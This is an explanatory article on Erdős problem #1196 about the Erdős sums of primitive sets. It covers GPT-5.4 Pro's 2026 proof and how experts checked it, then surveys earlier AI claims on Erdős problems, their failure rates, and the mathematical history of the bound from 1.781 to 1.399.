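# Why Erdős #1196 stood out among AI-solved Erdős problems

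## What is Erdős problem #1196, and how did an AI come to solve it?

Erdős problem #1196 is a question in number theory about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Three Hungarian mathematicians, Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi, conjectured the answer in the 1960s. Nobody proved their conjecture until 13 April 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro, a large language model from OpenAI, produced a proof in response to a single prompt from Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur in England.

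The number 1196 comes from erdosproblems.com, a website that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains. Erdős (1913–1996) spent most of his career travelling between conferences and other mathematicians' houses, and he posed questions wherever he went. The site has collected them since 2023 and holds more than 1,200, according to the BBC radio programme More or Less, in *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026). In August 2026, 652 were still open, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Each problem has its own page, which states the problem, summarises what is known about it, and has a comment thread. The problems differ enormously in difficulty and in how much people care about the answers, so solving one is not necessarily a significant achievement.

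### Primitive sets and the Erdős sum

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is *primitive* if no member divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive because 6 does not divide 10 or 15, and 10 does not divide 15. If 15 were replaced with 30, the set would no longer be primitive, because 6 and 10 both divide 30. Members of a primitive set may still share factors, as 6 and 10 share the factor 2.

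The prime numbers are the standard example of a primitive set. A prime has no divisors except 1 and itself, so no prime divides a different prime. The whole numbers from 101 to 200 also form a primitive set, because any larger multiple of a member is at least twice that member, and so at least 202.

Number theorists came to primitive sets in the 1930s through the much older study of abundant numbers. A number is abundant if its proper divisors add up to more than the number itself, as those of 12 do (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 16). Harold Davenport proved that abundant numbers make up a definite positive share of all whole numbers. Erdős soon found a more elementary proof that used primitive abundant numbers, and mathematicians then began to study primitive sets for their own sake (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*).

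Many primitive sets are infinite, so counting members is a poor way to compare them. Erdős used a weighted sum instead. For a primitive set A, the *Erdős sum* is

f(A) = the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a of A,

where log is the natural logarithm. For {6, 10, 15} the three terms are 1/(6 log 6) ≈ 0.0930, 1/(10 log 10) ≈ 0.0434 and 1/(15 log 15) ≈ 0.0246, which add up to about 0.161. Large numbers count for little. The hundred numbers from 101 to 200 together score only about 0.14, less than the three members of {6, 10, 15}.

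Jared Duker Lichtman, the number theorist who has worked most on these questions in recent years, told Quanta Magazine (2022) that the formula seems "completely alien and vague" at first. The reason for the weight is how it behaves on infinite sets. The sum of 1/(n log n) over all whole numbers from 2 to N is about log log N, so it grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Erdős proved in 1935 that no primitive set has an Erdős sum above a single fixed bound. The simpler weight 1/a has no such bound, because the primes form a primitive set and their reciprocals add up to infinity.

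The Erdős sum of the set of all primes is about 1.6366, and Erdős conjectured that no primitive set has a larger sum. That conjecture is problem #164 on Bloom's site, separate from #1196, and Lichtman (2022) proved it in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*.

### The conjecture, and the theorem that settled it

The primes have a high Erdős sum because of their smallest members. The prime 2 contributes about 0.72 and the prime 3 another 0.30. Problem #1196 concerns how large the sum can be for a primitive set whose members are all at least some threshold x.

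Under this restriction the primes do badly. Those above 1,000 score roughly 0.14 between them, and the figure keeps falling as the threshold rises. Other sets hold up much better, but Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that even the best of them are limited to a score of 1 in the long run. In symbols, for every primitive set A whose members are all at least x,

f(A) ≤ 1 + o(1) as x → ∞.

The term o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as x grows. It depends only on x, so the same bound must hold for every primitive set whose elements are all at least x. The bound needs this term because the set of all primes is allowed when x = 2, and its sum is 1.6366. The conjecture is that any excess over 1 disappears in the limit as more of the small numbers are excluded.

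The reason for 1, and not some smaller number, comes from sorting whole numbers by how many prime factors they have. Repeats count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. For any k, the numbers with exactly k prime factors form a primitive set, because a proper multiple of a number always has more prime factors than the number itself. The smallest number in the set is 2^k, so a large enough k puts the whole set above any threshold.

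The Erdős sums of these sets tend to 1 as k grows, which a rough count makes plausible. The weights of all whole numbers up to N add up to about log log N, and a typical number of that size has about log log N prime factors. The total weight is therefore spread over about log log N of these sets, or about 1 for each. Ofir Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong turned this estimate into a precise formula, quoted by Alexeev and colleagues, in which the sum falls short of 1 by about 0.0656 × k²/2ᵏ for large k. At k = 20, that main term is about 0.000025. The conjecture could not have been strengthened by lowering the constant, because at every threshold some of these sets would exceed any ceiling below 1.

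GPT-5.4 Pro's proof gave slightly more than the three Hungarians had asked for. The theorem is that if A is primitive and all its members are at least x, for some x ≥ 2, then

f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

The new term means that the sum is at most 1 + C/log x, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on x or A. The original conjecture required only that any excess over 1 shrink to zero as x grows, at any speed. The theorem also gives a rate, but it is slow. 1/log x is about 0.07 when x is a million and still about 0.004 when x is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Lichtman had proved the best earlier upper bound for large x, which was about 1.399.

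Accounts differ on when the conjecture was made. Alexeev and colleagues date it to 1966, and most reports that call it a 60-year-old problem agree with them. Lichtman had earlier dated it to 1968, and the oldest publication that the 2026 paper cites for the conjecture is a conference volume from 1970.

### From the prompt to the paper

Price has no formal training in mathematics and had not attended university, according to the Nature feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026). Price usually worked with Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Queens' College, Cambridge. Barreto solved one Erdős problem without AI in late 2025, before the two began giving open problems to ChatGPT, according to a profile in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity. They started with the free version and picked problems at random. An AI researcher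 later gave each of them a subscription to ChatGPT Pro, through which Price used GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*.

Price tried #1196 on an idle Monday afternoon without knowing its history. "I was just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes," Price told Scientific American. GPT-5.4 Pro ran for about 80 minutes on one prompt and returned what looked like a complete proof. It took about 30 more minutes to turn the argument into a formatted paper, according to The Decoder's report at the time, *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

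Price then asked another version of the model to verify the argument, and it found no errors. The check was sensible but provided only weak evidence that the proof was correct. Castelvecchi notes that language models used as checkers still miss many mistakes and report some that are not there. On Monday evening, Price had a candidate proof that nobody could yet vouch for, and did not know how important the conjecture was.

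Price sent the output to Barreto, who was the first to see its possible significance and alerted people who knew the field, including Lichtman. Lichtman was by then an assistant professor at Stanford University and had been thinking about this group of problems for seven years. He woke up to the message and, as he told More or Less, was "immediately very skeptical". The text was raw and badly organised, and he read and sifted for about an hour before he was convinced that the proof was correct and its idea good.

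Price also posted the solution on erdosproblems.com, where many specialists commented in the thread for #1196. The most prominent was Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, a Fields medallist who follows AI's progress in mathematics closely and often comments on the site. In a comment that The Decoder quoted, Tao wrote that the proof had brought out a link between the anatomy of integers and the theory of Markov processes. The anatomy of integers is the study of how the prime factors of typical large numbers are distributed, and a Markov process is a random process in which the next step depends only on the present state. If the link held up, Tao thought, it would be "a meaningful contribution to the anatomy of integers" apart from solving the problem.

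In an early reply in the thread, Barreto wrote that the model had taken a creative step that people had overlooked through years of work. He also said that he would soon be joining OpenAI's AI for Science team, so he was not a disinterested judge. Lichtman's praise is harder to discount because the proof surpassed his own best result. He called it a "Book Proof", a reference to Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. Physics World quoted the remark in *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

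Although the idea was praised, Lichtman told Scientific American that the writing in the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened the argument to make its main step clear, while others in the thread looked for variants and for other problems the method might solve.

Much of that work went into a joint paper, which Tao announced on 4 May, three weeks after Price's prompt, in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. Its eight authors are Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI, Yanyang Li of Southeast University in Nanjing, Jibran Iqbal Shah of the University of Toronto, and Quanyu Tang of Xi'an Jiaotong University. They released an early version while the work was still in progress because public interest was so great. The paper contains the theorem on #1196 and several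 other results from the same method.

The paper is also the best evidence for who did what. Alexeev and colleagues state in its disclosure of AI use that "an autonomous run" of GPT-5.4 Pro generated the initial proof of the theorem, and they link to the conversation. The run was autonomous in that no person supplied a mathematical idea between the prompt and the proof. A person had chosen the problem, and other people verified the answer and rewrote it. The authors used the model's proofs as starting points where suitable, take responsibility for the printed versions, and do not list the model as an author.

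Bloom now marks the conjecture as proved on the problem's page, *Erdős Problem #1196*, and notes that a computer has checked the proof. He credits the solution to GPT-5.4 Pro, "prompted by Price".

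## What were earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems like?

Between October 2025 and mid-February 2026, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to "solved". *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (Howlett, 2026) takes this figure from a public list of AI contributions that Tao started. Most of these contributions were *literature finds*, in which a model located an already published proof. Some other problems had wording that allowed an unintended, easier answer. Models used standard techniques to solve a few problems that had no known solution. By the time mathematicians heard about #1196 in April, they had seen several announced AI breakthroughs turn out to be less significant than claimed.

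### Proofs that somebody had already published

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none. A problem listed as open may therefore already have been solved. Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers, and other mathematicians have answered some of his questions without knowing that he had asked them.

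In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site when he noticed that #339 looked too easy to be open. Howlett reports that he gave the problem to ChatGPT, which returned a reference to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then tried this on other problems. Their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which the model located a published solution and ten more for which it found partial progress in print. At the end of October, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were open.

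Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president of science, wrote on social media that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdos problems," adding that all of them had been open for decades. Mathematicians and AI researchers quickly pointed out that the solutions were already in the literature, and Weil deleted the post. Cade Metz retold the episode in The New York Times the following January and quoted Bloom as saying that the model's work was still "surprising and useful" (Metz, *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*). One of the papers the model found was in German, and Bloom said he would never have found it on his own.

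Barreto and Price made a more innocent version of the same mistake two months later. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), they noticed that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for #333, a question about sums of sets of whole numbers, and wrote that he believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, a user called KoishiChan pointed out that a theorem Erdős and Donald Newman published in 1977 already settled the question. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was his second of this kind, and asked the site's members to search the literature more thoroughly.

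It is sometimes hard to tell whether a model has found an existing proof or worked one out itself. Problem #1089 is to find the smallest number of points in d-dimensional space that guarantees at least n different distances between them. For n = 2, the answer in the plane is four, because the corners of an equilateral triangle are all the same distance apart but any four points give at least two distances. In d dimensions, the answer for n = 2 is d + 2. Erdős wanted to know how the number grows with d for other values of n, and in particular whether it approaches a fixed multiple of dⁿ⁻¹.

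Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model, answered that it does, and that the multiple is 1/(n − 1)! for n ≥ 2. The agent combined an upper bound from a 1983 paper with a simple construction of a large set of points with few distinct distances. The mathematicians who checked the answer found that Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had already settled the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing it was one of Erdős's.

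Howlett credits Gemini with finding the 1981 remark, but Feng and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report that people found it afterwards. The log of the model's reasoning contains no sign that the model opened the 1981 paper, but the sequel comes up many times. The researchers therefore suspect what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution.

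### Questions that allowed an easier reading

Problem #124 concerns sums of powers. Take a few whole numbers, for example 3, 4 and 7, and list all their powers, starting each list with 1:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once. Erdős assumed that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each starting number d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

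In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev, who later co-wrote the paper on #1196, gave the problem to Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic. Aristotle writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. Within hours it produced a proof that passed the check, with no mathematical help from Alexeev.

The proof is short and uses a known result called Brown's criterion, which applies to a list of numbers in increasing order that starts with 1. If no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by more than 1, every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list. For each d and each entry x, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, all the entries smaller than x add up to at least x − 1, so the list meets the criterion.

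Erdős had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li. In that version, the lists don't have to start with 1 and can leave out any number of the small powers. Without the small powers, Brown's criterion no longer applies. In two other papers, Erdős left out a key hypothesis, which turned the problem into the easy one that Aristotle solved. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem and not "the" version, and that the 1996 question was still open.

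Bloom was impressed that an AI had found the solution, though he considered the proof very simple in hindsight. He also objected to phrases like "open for 30 years" because they suggest 30 years of effort. He wrote that many Erdős problems, including this one, had been forgotten, and that nobody had seriously tried to solve them.

The first answer to #728 ran into a similar difficulty. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Some answers are trivial. If a, b and n are all equal, for example, both products are n! × n!, so the first divides the second and the gap is n. The original wording did not rule out such cases, and it was unclear what Erdős had wanted. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a proof of one version, which Aristotle had written in Lean from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan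 (2026) reports that the forum discussed the vague wording and decided that the proof was only a partial result.

Lean cannot catch this kind of failure because it only checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is given. A person has to judge whether that statement is the one Erdős meant.

### New proofs by familiar methods

On 5 January Barreto went back to GPT-5.2 Pro and asked whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had now agreed on, in which a and b must both be clearly smaller than n. This condition excludes the trivial answers. The model answered that it could, and Aristotle turned its response into a complete Lean proof the next day. The proof shows that the gap can be as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many values of n.

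The argument sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The problem then reduces to showing that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). A theorem of Ernst Kummer makes it possible to check this one prime at a time. The number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) is the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For m = 3 and p = 2, the sum is 11 + 11 in binary, which has two carries, and C(6, 3) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice.

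A typical large m has many digits that are at least p/2, and each of them forces a carry. The proof needs an m that has many carries for every small prime, with none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. A counting argument shows that when M is large, only some of the values of m from M to 2M fail these conditions, so a suitable m exists.

Barreto said that no person's mathematical observation had gone into the second attempt, contrary to what some forum members thought, and Tao accepted this. People had chosen the problem, worked out its intended statement, and pushed the model to go further when its first proof fell short. Tao called the result a milestone, an Erdős problem that AI had solved "more or less autonomously" and for which nobody could find an earlier published solution.

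The method, however, was close to published work. Carl Pomerance had used similar ideas in a 2015 paper on the divisors of C(2n, n). When forum members asked him about the new proof, he replied that modifying his own argument should give a similar result, and he soon wrote a note doing so. Tao observed that the AI's solution was still the first to address the problem explicitly, partly because the original statement was so poor. He told Metz that the technology resembled "a really clever student who has memorised everything for the test" but lacks a deep understanding of the subject.

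Variations of the same argument solved problems #729 and #401 within a week. Barreto, who also co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper, stresses there that all three solutions closely follow earlier human arguments. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a retrospective from November, describes #728 as open but minor and the January solutions as low-hanging fruit.

For a short time, #281 looked like a stronger case. It concerns congruence classes, which are sets such as all the numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Suppose you have an infinite list of divisors, and that whichever remainder you choose for each, the resulting classes together cover almost all whole numbers. In 1980 Erdős and Graham asked whether some finite part of the list must already cover all but a tiny fraction, with the same cut-off point for every choice of remainders. In January 2026 Neel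 Somani put the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, which proved that the answer is yes using ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time.

Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" so far of an AI solving an open problem. The absence of mistakes impressed him more than the method. The argument depends on taking limits in the right order, and he thought earlier models would almost certainly have gotten this wrong. He put the result on his list under full AI solutions with no known predecessor.

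KoishiChan then found a much shorter solution using old results. A theorem by C. A. Rogers implies that, for a given finite list of divisors, the classes cover the least when every remainder is 0. With the divisors 2 and 4, for instance, the remainders 0 and 0 cover half of all whole numbers, while 0 and 1 cover three quarters. The question therefore only needs to be answered when all the remainders are 0, and Davenport and Erdős had done that in 1936. Rogers never published the theorem separately. It appeared in a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth, and very few papers cite it. Erdős seems not to have had it in mind when he posed the problem.

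Tao moved the entry to another part of the list. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes his judgement that the model's proof was "rather different" from earlier ones, so the proof of #281 still counts as new. But for decades, anyone who knew both results could easily have proved the theorem.

In mid-January, Tao wrote that the more of the work an AI did, the easier or less original the solution tended to be. Fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique. Moderately complicated and novel solutions came from long exchanges in which people and AI tools each contributed important steps. In the most difficult papers, people did the mathematics by mostly traditional means and used AI for secondary tasks such as code, references and pictures.

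### How often the attempts failed

People rarely announce that a model has failed to solve a problem. Tao (2026) warned on 17 January that this underreporting distorts the public's impression of what the tools can do, and recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording failures as well as successes. From its results, Tao put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that would still mean about six to twelve solutions. But the successes were overwhelmingly among the easiest problems, and Tao saw no sign that the tools could solve an Erdős problem of median difficulty.

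Most of the attempts in the database came from GPT-5.2 Pro. According to the site for the project, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that a model produced a claimed solution. Reviewers can then add a label such as "incorrect", "known" or "technicality", the last meaning that the answer fits the wording but misses the intended problem.

Google DeepMind's experiment gives a more detailed count. In early December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The agent's own checking left 212 answers that might be correct, and the mathematicians were able to give a definite verdict on 200 of them:

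| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Thirteen out of 700 is just under 2%, in line with Tao's estimate. Eight of the thirteen problems already had a solution in the literature. The other five answers, covering 0.7% of the 700 problems, seemed to be new, but three of them settled only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself and some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. They called the best one, on #1051, "slightly non-trivial".

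Checking whether a correct answer was new and addressed the right question was harder, and took longer, than finding errors in the proofs. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts learned more about the literature and the intended problems. Feng and colleagues regard five as an upper limit, because people may have found the same solutions years ago and thought them too minor to publish.

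Both estimates show that, at the start of 2026, an announcement of a solved Erdős problem meant little until an expert had looked at it. They predate GPT-5.4 Pro, so we can't use them to estimate how likely that model was to solve a randomly chosen problem.

### Why experts called the problems an uneven test

Erdős problems are convenient for testing AI because hundreds of open ones are collected in a single place, and most belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other parts of mathematics. But the open problems vary a lot in difficulty, which the "open" label doesn't show.

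One of the easy problems was #397, for which Aletheia and later GPT-5.2 Pro found the same simple counterexample. The problem was a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems their agent had settled were open "through obscurity rather than difficulty", and that the right expert could easily have answered any of them.

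Even a correct and new solution may not matter much to other mathematicians. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that most Erdős problems are individual questions whose answers won't necessarily have wider implications. Carlo Pagano, who worked on the Google DeepMind study, wanted AI tested on problems that mathematicians already know to be of broader interest.

In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), Tao still described the tools as very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, tedious work that people don't want to do. But he also spoke of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Bloom had told Metz in January that he had seen no evidence that AI could generate ideas that people couldn't, and that he would be surprised if this changed soon. Even by August 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI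 progress, Bloom thought that only three to five of the Erdős problems AI had solved would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

When the proof of #1196 appeared, the mathematician Joshua Zelinsky explained on Reddit's mathematics forum why it seemed different from what had come before, and gave four reasons:

1. The problem was fairly well known. It was not as famous as the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which is about writing 4/n as a sum of three fractions with numerator 1, but Zelinsky had already heard of it.
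2. People had worked on it. There was a lot of earlier research on the problem and on others closely related to it.
3. The AI had not made a small change to published work, or noticed that an obscure paper already contained most of the answer. Its approach went largely in a different direction from the existing literature.
4. Parts of the proof looked likely to inspire others, because the new direction seemed promising for similar problems.

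## How hard had specialists worked on the problem?

Specialists had worked on primitive sets since the 1930s, but few had worked on #1196 itself. Most of the published research concerned #164, the conjecture that the primes have the largest Erdős sum of any primitive set. Only Lichtman had published a better upper bound for #1196 than the one implicit in Erdős's 1935 paper. He got it by refining Erdős's argument, which uses only the largest prime factor of each number.

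### Erdős's argument from 1935

The argument measures a primitive set by the proportion of whole numbers that its multiples make up. Each member a of the set is assigned a family of multiples ab, where every prime factor of b is at least P(a), the largest prime factor of a. The family includes a itself, since b can be 1.

Take a = 6. Its largest prime factor is 3, so b can be any number that is not divisible by 2. The family is 6, 18, 30, 42 and so on, which is one whole number in every twelve. Its density, meaning the share of all whole numbers that it covers, is 1/12. In general, the density of a's family is

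(1/a) × the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below P(a).

The factor 1/a is the share of numbers that are multiples of a, and the product is the share of multipliers b with no prime factor below P(a). For a = 6 this gives 1/6 × 1/2.

In a primitive set, the families of different members never overlap. If the prime factors of a number n in the family of a are listed in increasing order, the factors of a come first, so a is the product of an opening stretch of the list. If n also belonged to the family of another member a′, then a′ would be the product of a different opening stretch. The longer stretch would contain the shorter one, so one member would divide the other, which a primitive set does not allow. Quanta Magazine's *Graduate Student's Side Project Proves Prime Number Conjecture* (2022) reports Lichtman's comparison with a dictionary, in which primes take the place of letters.

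For example, 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 is a multiple of every member of {6, 10, 15}, but it belongs only to the family of 6, because only 6 = 2 × 3 matches the start of its list of prime factors. The three families have densities 1/12, 1/30 and 1/45, which add up to about 0.139. For any primitive set, the densities add up to at most 1.

A theorem that Franz Mertens proved in the 19th century connects these densities to the Erdős sum. It says that for large x, the product of (1 − 1/p) over the primes below x is close to 1/(e^γ log x). Here γ ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant, and e^γ ≈ 1.781. At x = 100 the product is 0.1203 and the formula gives 0.1219. Setting x = P(a) and rearranging gives

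1/(a log P(a)) ≈ e^γ × (density of a's family).

The left side is almost the weight 1/(a log a) from the Erdős sum, except that log P(a) stands where log a should be. Since P(a) is never larger than a, the true weight is never larger than the left side. Adding up over the whole set gives

f(A) ≤ e^γ + o(1) ≈ 1.781

for primitive sets whose members are all at least x. Alexeev and colleagues point out that this bound is implicit in Erdős's 1935 paper. So when Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured a limit of 1 some thirty years later, a limit of 1.781 was already within reach.

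### Why the argument stops at 1.781

Replacing log a with log P(a) inflates the weight of every composite number, but by very different amounts. The weight of 1,024 = 2¹⁰ grows by a factor of 10, because log 1,024 is ten times log 2. The weight of 6 grows by a factor of 1.63, and the weight of 2,018 = 2 × 1,009 by a factor of only 1.10.

Numbers made of small primes are therefore easy to deal with, because a more careful count can recover most of what was lost in the replacement. Composites with one dominant prime factor, such as 2,018 = 2 × 1,009, are harder. If a primitive set consisted almost entirely of such composites, and their families covered almost all whole numbers, its Erdős sum would be close to 1.781, and Erdős's argument does not rule this out.

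Lichtman showed that the argument cannot rule this out, because it uses only part of the definition of a primitive set. He called a set *L-primitive* (L for "lexicographic") if no member belongs to the family of another. The set {10, 30} is not primitive, because 10 divides 30. But it is L-primitive, because 30 is 10 times 3, and 3 is smaller than 5, the largest prime factor of 10, so 30 is not in the family of 10.

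Erdős's argument needs only families that don't overlap, so it applies to every L-primitive set. Its bound is the best possible for these sets, because Lichtman proved that above any threshold there are L-primitive sets with Erdős sums as close to e^γ (about 1.781) as you like. Any proof of a lower limit for primitive sets therefore had to use a restriction that L-primitive sets don't share, such as the fact that a primitive set can't contain both 10 and 30.

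You can also run the method in reverse by starting with a number and repeatedly dividing by its largest prime factor. Starting from 30 gives the path 30 → 6 → 2 → 1, so 30 belongs only to the families of 30, 6 and 2. The other divisors, 3, 5, 10 and 15, are not on the path, so the method doesn't use the fact that they divide 30. Alexeev and colleagues describe the older work in these terms. The AI's proof replaced the fixed path with a random one.

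### Work on the companion problem

After 1935, specialists put most of their effort into #164, which asks for the best bound over all primitive sets, including those with small members. Such a bound also applies to sets of large numbers, so progress on #164 could in principle have helped with #1196.

*The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets* (Lichtman and Pomerance, 2018) gives the history of these bounds. Erdős and Zhenxiang Zhang calculated that the 1935 argument shows that every Erdős sum is below 2.886, and Robin lowered this bound to 2.77. In 1993 Erdős and Zhang lowered it to 1.84 with another method. Zhang also proved #164 for sets whose members have at most four prime factors, and showed that the primes have a larger Erdős sum than any set of numbers with exactly k prime factors, for k of at least 2. Clark then claimed a bound of e^γ for all primitive sets, but Lichtman and Pomerance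 found that his short argument seemed incomplete and gave a full proof of the same bound.

They also tried to settle #164 one prime at a time. A prime p is *Erdős-strong* if no primitive set whose members all have smallest prime factor p has a larger Erdős sum than p alone. If every prime is Erdős-strong, #164 follows. Lichtman and Pomerance showed that every odd prime among the first 100 million primes is Erdős-strong. But their test was an inequality that fails for 2 and, as Lichtman notes, for infinitely many other primes. He took this as a hint that the conjecture might be false, or at least impossible to prove without assuming something like the Riemann hypothesis.

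Another natural approach starts from the fact that the weight 1/(a log a) is the area under the curve a⁻ᵗ from t = 1 to infinity. It would therefore be enough to show that, for every t above 1, the primes have the largest sum of a⁻ᵗ among all primitive sets. The number theorists William Banks and Greg Martin had found that this is true only when t is above about 1.14. The conjecture is also sensitive to small changes. If you replace log a in the weight with log a + 1.04, some primitive set has a larger sum than the primes.

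Sárközy told Quanta Magazine that #164 "certainly seemed beyond reach" before Lichtman's proof. Martin, of the University of British Columbia, also thought the field had not been close to a proof.

None of this work improved the bound for #1196. The 1.84 and 1.781 that people proved for all primitive sets were no better, for large numbers, than the limit implicit in the 1935 paper:

| Work | Bound for every primitive set | Best limit for #1196 at that point |
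|---|---|---|
| Erdős (1935) | 2.886 (calculated later) | 1.781 (implicit) |
| Erdős and Zhang (1993) | 1.84 | 1.781 |
| Lichtman and Pomerance | 1.781 | 1.781 |
| Lichtman (2022) | 1.6366 (the sum for the primes) | 1.399 |

### The second-largest prime factor

Lichtman's advance in 2022 was to show that no primitive set can contain too many composite numbers like 2,018, as he told Oxford Mathematics (2022).

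Lichtman measured how far a composite number a is from being prime by the value v in a = P(a)^(1+v), where P(a) is the largest prime factor of a. This value is 9 for 1,024, 0.63 for 6 and 0.10 for 2,018. Erdős's replacement multiplies the weight of a by exactly 1 + v. Lichtman proved that if every number in a primitive set of composites has v below some level t between 0 and 1, their families cover at most a share of about √t of the whole numbers. Erdős had only the trivial bound of 1. The share is at most about 32% for t = 0.1 and about 10% for t = 0.01.

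To prove this, he attached to each member a the families of certain multiples ac as well as its own. The prime factors of c must lie between the second-largest prime factor of a and a fixed power of it, with exponent 1/√v. Quanta Magazine uses the example of 618 = 2 × 3 × 103. The second-largest prime factor is 3, and v is about 0.39, so the range runs from 3 to just under 6. So c can be any product of 3s and 5s, and 618 gains the families of 618 × 3, 618 × 5, 618 × 9, 618 × 15 and so on.

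These families are still separate from one another, even across different members of the set. This step requires the set to be primitive, not just L-primitive, because an overlap would make one member divide another or break the limits on the sizes of the primes. Each extra family is a stretched copy of the original, with 1/c of its density. Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that the extra multiples "grow like weeds and take over some of the space". By Mertens' theorem, the values of 1/c add up to about 1/√v, so the full collection has about 1/√v times the density of the original families. Its density cannot exceed 1, so the original families have density at most √v.

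It remains to find the worst case. To make its Erdős sum as large as possible, a set would put as much density as the √v limit allows at each level, starting from the lowest, where Erdős's argument loses least. At level v the true weight is 1/(1 + v) times the weight in Erdős's argument. Averaging that factor over the worst case gives

∫₀¹ dv / (2√v (1 + v)) = π/4 ≈ 0.785.

Multiplying by e^γ gives about 1.399, the new limit for #1196.

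This saving was enough for #164, though small numbers needed extra care. Lichtman showed that every primitive set without 2 has an Erdős sum below 1.60, compared with 1.6366 for the primes. He covered sets containing 2 by proving that every odd prime is Erdős-strong. James Maynard, his doctoral adviser at Oxford, called the final comparison a "numerical moment of truth" and wondered whether luck had played a part.

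Lichtman's saving, a factor of 0.785, was well short of what #1196 needed. Bringing 1.781 down to 1 would require a factor of about 0.561. He noted that an exponent larger than 1/√v would improve the constant, but that his proof that the families are separate did not allow one.

In the discussion of #1196 on Bloom's site, Lichtman said he had long wanted to extend the argument by repeating the step k times, to follow the k largest prime factors of each number. In the 2022 proof, each composite has a single measurement v, and finding the worst case means working out one integral. With k primes, it means solving an optimisation problem over a k-dimensional integral, which he described as "quite complicated". Over the years he had asked Noam Brown at OpenAI about it, and more recently Freddie Manners at Google DeepMind, with mixed results for small k. He does not say which AI models, if any,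 they tried.

There was also an indirect route through a much broader conjecture by Banks and Martin, which compares primitive sets whose members have at least k prime factors with the set of all numbers that have exactly k. The original version is false when the prime 2 is allowed. Lichtman restated it for odd primes and observed that the new version would imply #1196. But he could prove it only for k = 1, and deriving #1196 requires it for arbitrarily large k.

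### How many people worked on it, and for how long

The published record doesn't show 60 years of continuous effort on #1196, which Physics World describes as a problem that mathematicians "had worked on for 60 years without success". Erdős repeated the question in a 1980 survey, and Sárközy included it in two later surveys, but Lichtman wrote in 2022 that "not much has been proven in this direction until very recently".

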